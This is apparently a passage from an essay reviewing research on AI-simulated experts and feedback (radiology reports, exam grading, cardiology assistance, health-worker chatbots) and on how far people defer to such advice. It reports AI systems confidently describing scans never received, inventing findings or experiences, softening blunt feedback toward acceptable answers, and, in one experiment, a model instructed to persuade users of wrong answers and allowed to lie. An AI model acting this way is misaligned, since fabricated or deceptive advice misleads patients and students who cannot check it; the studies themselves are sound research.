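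A twin may also be less blunt than the person it simulates. In the 19 studies, twins' answers correlated less with people's when some answers were more socially acceptable than others, and the twins tended to choose the acceptable ones. If a supervisor would tell a student to drop a chapter, the supervisor's twin might suggest "further developing" it. The bland feedback from Grammarly's named experts fits this pattern.

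An unusual comment from a twin does not prove that the twin matches the student's particular supervisor. The comment may come from the supervisor's writings, but it may also be a caricature, a chance variation or, if it reports an experience, an invention.

None of these studies asked professors to judge imitations of their own feedback. The Dennett experiment comes closest, but Dennett answered questions about philosophy and did not comment on anyone's draft. A suitable test would have a supervisor review a set of new drafts before seeing any simulated comments. The model would then review the same drafts three times, once imitating her, once imitating one of her colleagues and once without a persona. The version imitating her would capture her individual judgment only if it anticipated more of her comments than the other two versions did, particularly comments her colleagues did not make.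 She would also have to review some of the drafts again a few weeks later, since her own comments would vary from one review to the next.

A student can try a small version with an old draft that her supervisor has marked, as long as she doesn't give the model those comments. She can ask for one review from the twin and one from the same model without a persona, then look for supervisor comments that only the twin anticipated. If there are none, she has no evidence from this test that the twin is more than a generic reviewer with her supervisor's name. A few matches on one draft could be luck, so she would need to test several old drafts before relying on the twin to predict her supervisor's comments on a new one.

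## Do simulated radiologists and teachers give the corrections real ones give?

In some professions, correcting other people's work is routine and leaves a record. A radiologist corrects a trainee's report before it goes into the patient's file, and a lecturer writes model answers before marking an exam. Researchers can therefore compare a language model's corrections with the professional's for the same case. If a trainee's report omits a mass and the radiologist adds it, they can check whether the language model also catches the omission.

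The same record can make a test too easy if it gives the model the professional's correction, because the model then only has to recognise and explain it. People who turn to a simulated expert usually have no correction to provide.

### Explaining a radiologist's corrections

In teaching hospitals, a resident (a doctor training in a specialty) often drafts the report on a scan, and an attending (a senior radiologist) corrects it. Attendings have less and less time to explain their corrections. *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (Verdone, Cardall and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could explain the corrections instead. The researchers collected 35,755 pairs of draft and final reports on breast scans from an American medical centre.

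GPT-4o first listed the most common differences in 5,000 of the pairs, and the researchers used the list to define three kinds of error. A draft could omit or add an important finding, describe a finding in the wrong terms, or give a final assessment that its findings did not support. The assessment is a category on the standard BI-RADS scale, which runs from 0 (more imaging needed) to 6 (cancer already confirmed by biopsy).

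Four attendings and four residents then read another 100 pairs and marked which errors each draft contained. They saw GPT-4o's answers only after they had finished marking, so the model could not influence their judgements. They then rated whether its feedback was helpful.

| Error in the draft | Agreement with the attendings' majority | Cohen's kappa | Rated helpful by attendings | Rated helpful by residents |
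|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or added findings | 90.5% | 0.79 | 87.8% | 89.8% |
| Wrong or missing descriptions | 78.3% | 0.55 | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Unsupported assessment | 90.4% | 0.62 | 87.0% | 92.0% |

The agreement figures exclude the five to eight pairs per error that split the attendings evenly, which were probably among the hardest. The 90.4% for assessments is also less impressive than it looks, because attendings saw this error in only about 15% of drafts and a program that never reported it would have agreed with them about 85% of the time. Kappa corrects for this, so it is lower for assessments than for findings.

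GPT-4o agreed with the eight readers about as well as they agreed with one another. When the researchers replaced each reader in turn with GPT-4o, agreement hardly changed. Descriptions caused the most trouble, partly because the centre's 18 teaching attendings in breast imaging had different habits. Some gave the size and position of every cyst, while others wrote only that both breasts contained benign cysts. One attending could therefore correct a resident for something another would consider a matter of style.

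The helpfulness ratings show that readers liked the explanations, but nobody tested whether the residents' later drafts improved.

GPT-4o was given only text, not the scans. For findings and descriptions, it compared the draft with the attending's final report, so a real radiologist had already found the errors. For the assessment, it had only the draft, so it could check only whether the draft was consistent with itself.

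In an example from the researchers' prompt, the attending noticed a possible distortion in the right breast and asked for more images, while the resident reported nothing suspicious and recommended a routine check in a year. A model with both reports can point out the distortion the resident left out. With only the resident's draft, it would probably find nothing to correct, because the draft's conclusion follows from its findings.

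The system could thus help a resident whose attending has corrected a report without explaining why. It could not replace the attending, because it needs a final report as input, and a patient who cannot reach a radiologist does not have one.

### Models that read the images

A patient who uploads a scan needs a model that can interpret images. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India has tested models' ability to do this on deliberately difficult cases. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, published in September 2025, radiologists correctly diagnosed 83% of 50 cases, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model scored 51%.

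The lab's second version, from 2026, compared 16 models with radiologists on 200 cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the models and came close to the radiologists. But the main score also depended on confidence. A correct diagnosis given with high confidence earned full points, a wrong one lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. The maximum was 2,000 points, or ten per case, so a fully confident answer with probability p of being right earns on average

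10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is negative when p is below one half, so a model that is more likely to be wrong than right does better by answering "I don't know."

The radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often. A patient who cannot check a diagnosis has little besides the model's apparent confidence to judge it by, and for many of these models, confidence was a poor indicator of accuracy. The models that confidently described scans they had never received are an extreme case of this problem.

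Stronger general models have come out since this test, and some models are built specifically for radiology. Harrison.ai claims that its model Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed the short-case part of the exam that certifies British radiologists, while every other model in the comparison failed, according to Axis Imaging News. The company made this claim while announcing its own product, which drafts reports for a radiologist to review.

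### Practice patients and case presentations

Medical students practising for a clinical exam normally need an actor to play the patient and an examiner with a checklist to correct them. *LLM-Powered Virtual Patient Agents for Interactive Clinical Skills Training with Automated Feedback* (Voigt, Sugamiya and colleagues, 2025) simulates both with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. The student talks to an animated patient who can move on request. A virtual tutor then goes through a record of everything said and done, fills in the checklist, and writes a summary with a score.

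Eighteen people tried the system in a ten-minute neurological examination of the arms and rated their agreement with the tutor's scores at 4.39 out of 5. This is much weaker evidence than the agreement in the radiology study, because the participants did not score the performance themselves before seeing the tutor's score. They were also judging scores of their own performance, and an experienced doctor who does well and gets a high score has little reason to object.

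Only eight of the 18 were physicians with more than five years' experience, and six were students. The tutor also had the examiner's checklist, which set out what a competent student should do. A harder test would have examiners mark recordings of good and bad examinations, and then compare their marks with the tutor's.

*CaseMaster* (Ouyang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deals with a later stage of the work, in which a student presents a patient's history, examination findings, diagnosis and treatment plan to other doctors. Students often do not know what their instructors expect from these presentations, and the more talkative students can dominate group practice. After interviewing six medical educators, the researchers built a tool in which a language model generates material to help students prepare. The students then compare their solutions with reference answers.

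Twelve medical students used CaseMaster and a simpler tool. The results suggested that CaseMaster improved their presentations and confidence and reduced their workload, though this is tentative with so few students. Five experienced educators also saw promise in it. The comparison doesn't separate the model's contribution from the benefit of a clear structure and a reference answer, which a textbook could provide.

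### Exam feedback with the correct answers supplied

A lecturer with 300 students can write solutions to an exam but can't comment on each student's work. In January 2024, 70 students in an introductory statistics course in Munich took a mock exam online and received individual feedback from GPT-4. For each of the 38 questions, the model had the lecturer's solution and scoring guidelines as well as the student's answer. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, checked all 2,389 comments.

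At least one error appeared in 167 comments (7%). The rate was 2.6% when the student's answer was correct and 11% when it was wrong, which is when students most needed the feedback.

The supplied solutions did not prevent these errors because feedback also has to explain the result that a solution gives. In 14 comments on a chi-squared calculation, GPT-4 showed the lecturer's shortcut formula but explained a different method. In 30 comments on a regression, it mistook a variable for whether a household had children for the number of children. In 34 comments on quartiles, it used an earlier table instead of the one the exam had just introduced.

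The lecturer's solution can also cause errors if the model follows it too literally. Ten students correctly wrote that each extra euro of household income goes with 0.3021 euros more holiday spending. GPT-4 told them the right answer was 30 cents, probably because the solution gave that figure.

The mistakes about quartiles and children account for 64 of the 167 faulty comments. Because the same mistakes recurred, a lecturer could have caught many of them by reading five or ten comments on each question before releasing the rest.

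Students are less reliable at catching errors. They can probably see that 0.30 euros and 30 cents are the same, but a beginner may believe a fluent explanation that confuses two types of variable. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of respondents rated the comments useful, but this is weak evidence that they noticed the errors.

The comments mostly dealt with the question at hand. In a sample of 276, 97% explained why the answer was right or wrong, 44% explained the underlying concept and 21% suggested how students could monitor their own learning. Students who gave the same correct answer sometimes got very different feedback, from a single line of confirmation to an explanation of the concepts.

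Herklotz and colleagues did not compare GPT-4 with human markers, because the realistic alternative in such a large course was no individual feedback. GPT-4's comments were free of errors 93% of the time, which is attractive compared with no individual feedback, but the study did not measure whether students learned from them.

### Reviewing AI feedback automatically

A second model could check the comments before students see them. In *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), one model acts as the tutor and another, the "dean", approves its feedback, chooses among several versions or requests a new one. The dean uses 16 criteria. Six concern the content, such as whether the feedback is specific, and seven concern its educational value, such as whether it suggests next steps. The other three cover whether the feedback contradicts the student's work, itself or known facts.

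To find out how well models can do this, Qian and colleagues had three researchers label 200 pieces of feedback on imitation computer science assignments. They compared these labels with labels from four OpenAI models, the most capable being o3-pro, and from GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 100 of the human-labelled examples. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

| Reviewer | All criteria | Content | Educational value | False or contradictory claims |
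|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models prompted with examples, average | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 trained on human labels | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Human coders, average | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

On content, the prompted models agreed with people barely more than they would by chance. Adding examples to the prompt made almost no difference, but training on human labels helped considerably. The trained model did slightly better overall than the human coders, though the human figures come from only 16 pieces of feedback that the coders used for practice.

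The trained model was still much worse than people at spotting false claims, which is the main reason to have a reviewer. The best prompted model, o3-pro, reached 0.43 on these criteria. But the human coders could consult labels from o3 and o3-pro when deciding what counted as false, so the comparison may favour those two models.

Accuracy alone would have hidden the problem with content. Two other versions of GPT-4.1, trained partly or wholly on examples with written explanations, matched 67.5% of the human content labels but had a kappa of zero. A reviewer that gave the same rating every time would get this result. The prompted models were less accurate, at 59 to 66%.

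Qian and colleagues used the trained reviewer to compare ten tutor models from 2025 or earlier. It flagged false or contradictory claims in about 20% of the feedback from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and in 0.5% of the feedback from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewer agrees only modestly with people on such claims, so these rates are better evidence of which of the two models is more reliable than of how many errors a lecturer should expect.

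### What a writing adviser notices

Matching a teacher's comments reproduces only part of what the teacher does. *The place and value of the human advisor* (Campitelli, 2026), by an academic skills adviser at the University of Melbourne, argues that individual appointments about writing should remain a human job. An adviser can see that a student is confused or close to tears, and can soften the message, slow down or refer her to a counsellor, whereas a model has only the text the student types.

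A student learning English as an additional language came to one appointment with a paper that discussed slavery in the United States as though it still existed. Campitelli led the student to recognise the mistake. They then discussed requesting an extension, because the paper was due within hours and could not be submitted as it was. A current chatbot would very likely catch the historical error, but it could suggest an extension only if the student mentioned the deadline.

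Advisers also watch for students who come too often. About 85% of the equivalent teams at Australian institutions limit use, partly for fairness and partly to encourage independence. A student can return to a chatbot many times in one night, and its developer has a commercial reason to want that. A student who has to explain an argument aloud to an adviser may also find its gaps herself. Students could use a model to question them in this way, but Campitelli expects most to simply request feedback.

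This argument comes from a member of the profession and is not based on a trial comparing advisers with chatbots. Some of its claims about what models cannot do may not hold for long. A more lasting point is that an adviser knows things that are not in the draft, including the student's manner, notes from earlier appointments and what a particular lecturer likes.

Campitelli also notes that AI feedback is available without an appointment and that some students find it less embarrassing to show a chatbot their mistakes. The article favours having the model correct surface errors before the adviser discusses the argument. This would save scarce appointments for work that needs a person, but it would not help a student whose university has no advisers.

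### Specialist advice for general cardiologists

Doctors who cannot reach a specialist can also ask a model for advice and still make the decision themselves. Inherited diseases of the heart muscle can cause sudden death in young adults, yet more than half of US states have no specialist centre for the best-known one, hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu et al., 2026) tested whether AMIE, an experimental Google system, could help general cardiologists with such cases. This version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, searched the web and criticised its own drafts.

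The trial used the records of 107 patients referred to a specialist centre at Stanford. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each case, and one of them, chosen at random, could read AMIE's assessment and ask it questions. Specialists then compared the two assessments without knowing which doctor had used AMIE.

| Specialists' judgement | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall (20.6% were ties) | 46.7% | 32.7% |
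| Contained a clinically significant error | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Omitted important content | 17.8% | 37.4% |

The reduction in omissions is the strongest result (p = 0.002). The overall preference is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the researchers tested the two percentages as if they came from separate groups, when both are shares of the same 107 choices. AMIE's side was preferred in 50 cases and the other side in 35, and a sign test on those 85 cases gives a p-value of about 0.13.

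The specialists more often preferred the assisted doctors' treatment plans and choice of further tests, but found no clear difference in diagnosis or referral decisions. The cases came from past records, so the trial could not show whether patients would have done better.

AMIE, like GPT-4o in the radiology study, depended on earlier work by professionals. It worked from written reports of the heart scans and other tests, while the cardiologists could also look at the original images. It also lacked the dates of the tests, so in one case it concluded that one of two measurements of heart function must be wrong, when the patient had received treatment between them.

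The cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements by AMIE in 6.5% of cases. In one case, AMIE described a muscle abnormality that was not in the scan report, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. The withdrawal is only mildly reassuring, because the doctor had to know which claim to question, and because simulated peer reviewers also dropped valid objections when authors argued with them.

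An earlier study of AMIE, *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (2024), helps explain why the combination worked. Of the general cardiologists' errors, 92% were omissions, while 65% of AMIE's were suggestions of unnecessary care. A cardiologist can use AMIE's list to catch a test she forgot and ignore the tests the patient does not need. A patient using such a system alone would have no cardiologist to rule out the unnecessary tests.

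But doctors do not always benefit from a model's advice. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe two earlier trials with GPT-4, a much older model. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians worked through five cases between November 2023 and April 2024, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5% higher on decisions about care. In the other trial, which tested diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than either group, so the doctors who had it would have done better on average by adopting its answers.

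## Do people defer too much to a simulated expert?

In the diagnosis trial with GPT-4, doctors relied on the model too little. Critics of borrowed names and credentials worry about the opposite mistake, in which a title or a famous name leads people to accept wrong advice that they would otherwise have rejected. Testing this requires giving people the same wrong advice with and without the title:

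effect of the title = P(accept | wrong advice, title) − P(accept | wrong advice, no title)

Suppose 60 of 100 patients follow a chatbot's wrong advice when it has no title, and 70 of 100 follow it when the chatbot calls itself a radiologist. The title accounts for only ten of the 70 mistakes. The other 60 come from general trust in fluent advice and would happen without the title. A study that tested only the "radiologist" version could not separate these effects. A full test would also include correct advice, because a title that makes people accept more advice of every kind does some good as well as harm.

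### Health workers and four chatbots

The closest study to such a test is *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* by Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026). In August 2024 they interviewed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, none of whom had used a chatbot based on a language model. These workers, called ASHAs, are local women who provide basic care and often have no supervisor nearby. The researchers showed the workers mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations with prepared answers, so the results do not depend on any particular model.

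Four chatbots gave the same advice but presented it differently. When a worker asked about the BCG vaccine, for example, the neutral chatbot said to give it at birth, or within the first year if missed. Another added that 84% of ASHAs in the area did this, a third attributed the advice to Radhika, an ASHA nearby, and the fourth attributed it to Health Department guidelines. Some questions were routine, while others concerned conflicts between the official rules and village life, such as a family that opposes a hospital birth. About half of the chatbots' answers in the main test were wrong. Each worker read four conversations and said whether she would follow the advice.

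| Voice of the chatbot | Followed correct advice, routine | Followed wrong advice, routine | Followed correct advice, conflict | Followed wrong advice, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8% | 55.6% | 85.7% | 53.3% |
| Statistics about other ASHAs | 86.7% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| Story about a fellow ASHA | 75.0% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 100.0% |
| Health Department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 7.1% |

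The workers followed at least 90% of the wrong advice from the friendly chatbot that told stories about a colleague, but less than 10% of the wrong advice from the official one. They still followed about 90% of the official chatbot's correct answers. Yet they liked it least of the designs; it won 11 of its 61 side-by-side comparisons, while the friendly one won 53.

This contradicts the simple version of the worry, since the voice with the most formal authority led to far fewer mistakes than the neutral one. The percentages come from small numbers. They imply that workers accepted two of 25 wrong answers from the Health Department, 18 of 33 from the neutral chatbot and 34 of 36 from the friendly one. Still, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

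Wadhwa and colleagues think the official tone made the workers slow down and compare the advice with their training. But the wrong answers also differed in how easy they were to catch. On hospital births, the official chatbot said that the guidelines told ASHAs not to insist if the family refused, which contradicts what the workers had learned. The friendly one said that an ASHA at the same health centre had stopped counselling the family, which is plausible. So the workers may have rejected the official chatbot's errors because they knew the guidelines, not because its tone made them more careful.

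Patients and students are rarely in that position, because a patient does not know the radiologists' guidelines and a student has nothing to compare with a comment in a famous scholar's name. In one respect, the friendly chatbot is more like a named persona than the official one is, because it presents its advice as coming from a person's experience, which the user cannot check. One worker said she believed the advice because a fellow ASHA "knows what happens in our kind of village". Gwern's simulated critic, which claims to have tried a method a hundred times, would be persuasive for the same reason. The results are compatible with a narrower worry, that a name does the most harm when it comes with invented experience.

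### The same advice under different labels

Other experiments on sources mostly compare human and AI labels. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered survey experiment, participants found advice more credible and more worth taking when the label named a licensed nurse as the source than when it named an AI. But the effect was modest, and whether the advice matched their intuitions mattered more.

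*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) measured how trust in a text depends on its label and on who actually wrote it. Average trust was 3.80 for texts labeled as human and 3.67 for those labeled as AI. The real author made a larger difference, but in favor of AI, with texts by a language model averaging 3.85 and texts by people 3.62. Trust was highest, at 3.92, for model-written text with a human label, which is also what readers get from a simulated expert that passes for a real one.

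In the 2024 paper *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated advice labelled "human" as slightly more reliable than advice labelled "AI", but they rated advice labelled "human + AI" no higher than "AI" alone. This suggests that a service may gain little credibility by saying that people helped to train its feedback, though a famous name might have more effect than an anonymous human.

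These studies measured what people thought of the advice, which may differ from what they do with it. In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians diagnosed chest X-rays using advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses significantly less accurate whether or not it had the AI label.

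A few researchers have given chatbots expert titles or descriptions. Wadhwa and colleagues cite a study by Kollerup and others in which statements about an AI dermatologist's ability and integrity changed how much users said they trusted it, even though its medical information did not change. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), one chatbot made a false claim about health or nutrition and, for some participants, a second chatbot with the title "Dr." corrected it. Because the chatbot with the title gave accurate information, the experiment cannot show whether a title makes people less likely to reject an error.

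None of these experiments compared how people respond to the same wrong advice from a chatbot with and without an expert's name or title, and no such test seems to have been published. So the central claim about false authority is untested. Kaag may be right that the names in Grammarly's tool made its feedback feel more credible, but nobody has measured whether the names led users to accept more bad edits.

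### Persuasion by an assistant with no title

People also defer to chatbots that claim no expertise. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to decide on a budget for a fictional city that was considering automatic flood barriers. A group of experts recommended setting money aside for the risks, which would leave less for other services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again.

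Every participant heard the same counterarguments, in one of four styles. The assistant was either neutral or warm, with greetings, praise and emojis, and it either did or did not explain its points using the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Confidence in the experts fell most when the assistant was neutral and made no personal references. Warmth alone and personal references alone each made the drop about seven points smaller. Using both made it 3.6 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance.

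The style had no detectable effect on the decision. Depending on the condition, 54 to 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. Participants who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI were more likely to side with the assistant, even though they rated its competence lower.

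The scenario had no correct answer, so these switches were not necessarily mistakes. The experiment also doesn't show that people trust an AI more than experts. The assistant spoke after the experts, who could not reply, and each of its answers ended by encouraging the participant to reconsider the budget. A human critic with the same arguments might have changed as many minds. But the results show that an assistant without a title can turn most supporters of an expert recommendation against it.

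### Advisers that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants 30 two-option questions that had correct answers, mostly on physics, probability and logic. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. The researchers instructed it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to lie. Depending on the condition, it was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

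The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer to that last question.

| Last question | Participants learned the correct answer each time | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they had answered correctly and confidently | Yes | 67% | 21% |
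| One they had answered correctly and confidently | No | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the correct answer after each conversation became more sceptical of a bad adviser. Those who did not were about as likely to follow an adviser that had been wrong four times as one that had been right four times; the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. In the last row, participants started about 95% sure of a correct answer, and almost half of those with the bad adviser abandoned it.

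Like the participants without feedback, a student with a simulated reviewer seldom finds out whether a particular comment was right, so using the same reviewer for a long time may not teach her when to ignore it. She may even trust it too much from the start. Jones and colleagues found that participants mostly trusted advisers from the first conversation, rather than gradually as the researchers had expected, and became less trusting only when they saw errors.

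The third experiment also tested advice without arguments. Some participants saw only a line stating that "the LLM Assistant" considered a certain answer correct. This persuaded 17% on the last question, compared with 42% for a conversation with the model. Much of the influence therefore came from the model's arguments for its answer.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, with both arguing for assigned answers. Participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with the human advisers in 65%. When the assigned answer to the last question was false, which is the more relevant case for overreliance, GPT-5 persuaded 63% of participants and the human advisers persuaded 33%.

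The human advisers were other participants recruited online, so the experiment did not compare the model with professors or doctors. Their messages were typically a quarter as long as the model's. Both kinds of adviser were called only "an advisor". Almost everyone who talked to the model recognised it as an AI, while about half of those with a human adviser wrongly believed it was one. Those who made this mistake were persuaded about as often as those who knew they were talking to a person (51% against 47%), so in this case believing the adviser was an AI made little difference.

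Simulated experts in actual use are unlikely to be as persuasive when they are wrong, because they are not instructed to defend falsehoods. But they can still argue fluently for a mistake, and the user then faces much the same problem.

### How often users check an answer

Outside experiments, users can ask for evidence or object. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from two public collections of conversations that run up to 2025. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies and continued without visible doubt in the rest.

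This is not a rate of overreliance, because many of the accepted answers were presumably correct and the records do not show whether users checked elsewhere. On the other hand, a reply such as "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although it only sends the question back to the same chatbot.

The answers appealed to authority far more often than they gave a web address. Biswas and Lin detected references to research, experts or other outside authorities in 31.9% of the answers to which users gave such replies, but a written web address in only 1.33%. Their detector was right in about two thirds of the cases they reviewed, so the first figure may be closer to 21%, which is still about 16 times the second.

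These appeals did not seem to reassure users much. Users were somewhat more likely to question an answer that contained one, perhaps because such answers deal with more disputable subjects. They raised many doubts and objections in 14.0% of conversations seeking technical help, compared with 5.2% of those seeking help with writing. This may be because people notice a bad answer immediately when a program fails to run, but have no such signal with a draft. The study did not analyze simulated experts separately, so it cannot show whether giving the model a role or a name makes users check less.

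### What disclaimers achieve

Grammarly and Character.AI both pointed to disclaimers in their defence, but general-purpose models now rarely include a disclaimer that they are not doctors. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, to an average of 0.97% for the four from 2025. Results for images were less consistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash still included a disclaimer in 69% of its answers about chest X-rays, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never did.

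Advice to see a professional, which did not count as a disclaimer in that study, remains common. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026) reported on 41 models' answers to mental health questions. About 85% of the answers recommended consulting a professional, but only 11% said that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified to give medical advice. Qwen 3.5 Plus gave this disclaimer in 91% of its answers, while 21 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, gave it in fewer than 2%.

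Answers also recommended a professional less often when the question read like a clinician's notes (66%) than when it seemed to come from a patient or relative (95%). Flathers and colleagues did not give the models an expert role. A model playing a psychiatrist might give even fewer disclaimers, because saying "I am not a doctor" would break the role.

It is unclear how much patients lose when the disclaimer disappears. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short texts on finance, medicine and AI. Each text had a disclaimer at the top, one at the end, or none. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. Some took a warning about possible errors as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. This evidence is weak because the sample was small and because participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12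 out of 5 on texts that had no disclaimer, so the question evidently did not measure what it was supposed to.

When Jones and colleagues gave participants a bad adviser, they warned them that it "may not always be correct" and told them to think critically. Most of those without feedback still changed their answers on questions they were unsure about. The warning was not enough to prevent this, and because everyone received it, the results cannot show whether it helped at all.

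More specific warnings seem to work better. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed described cases with a simulated AI assistant and reported their trust in it after each one. When they disagreed with a wrong diagnosis from the assistant, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% of the time if it was lower. When trust was high, showing people reasons the advice might be wrong reduced this overreliance, as did making them pause before deciding. Each group had only 20 doctors, but lay people answering science questions also benefited.

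A counterargument shows the user where to look for a mistake, unlike a disclaimer, which only warns that there may be one. A student who receives a confident comment in a famous scholar's name can start a new conversation, leave out the name, and ask the model for the best case against following the comment. If she finds that case as convincing as the comment, she should check the point in another source or with a person before making the change.
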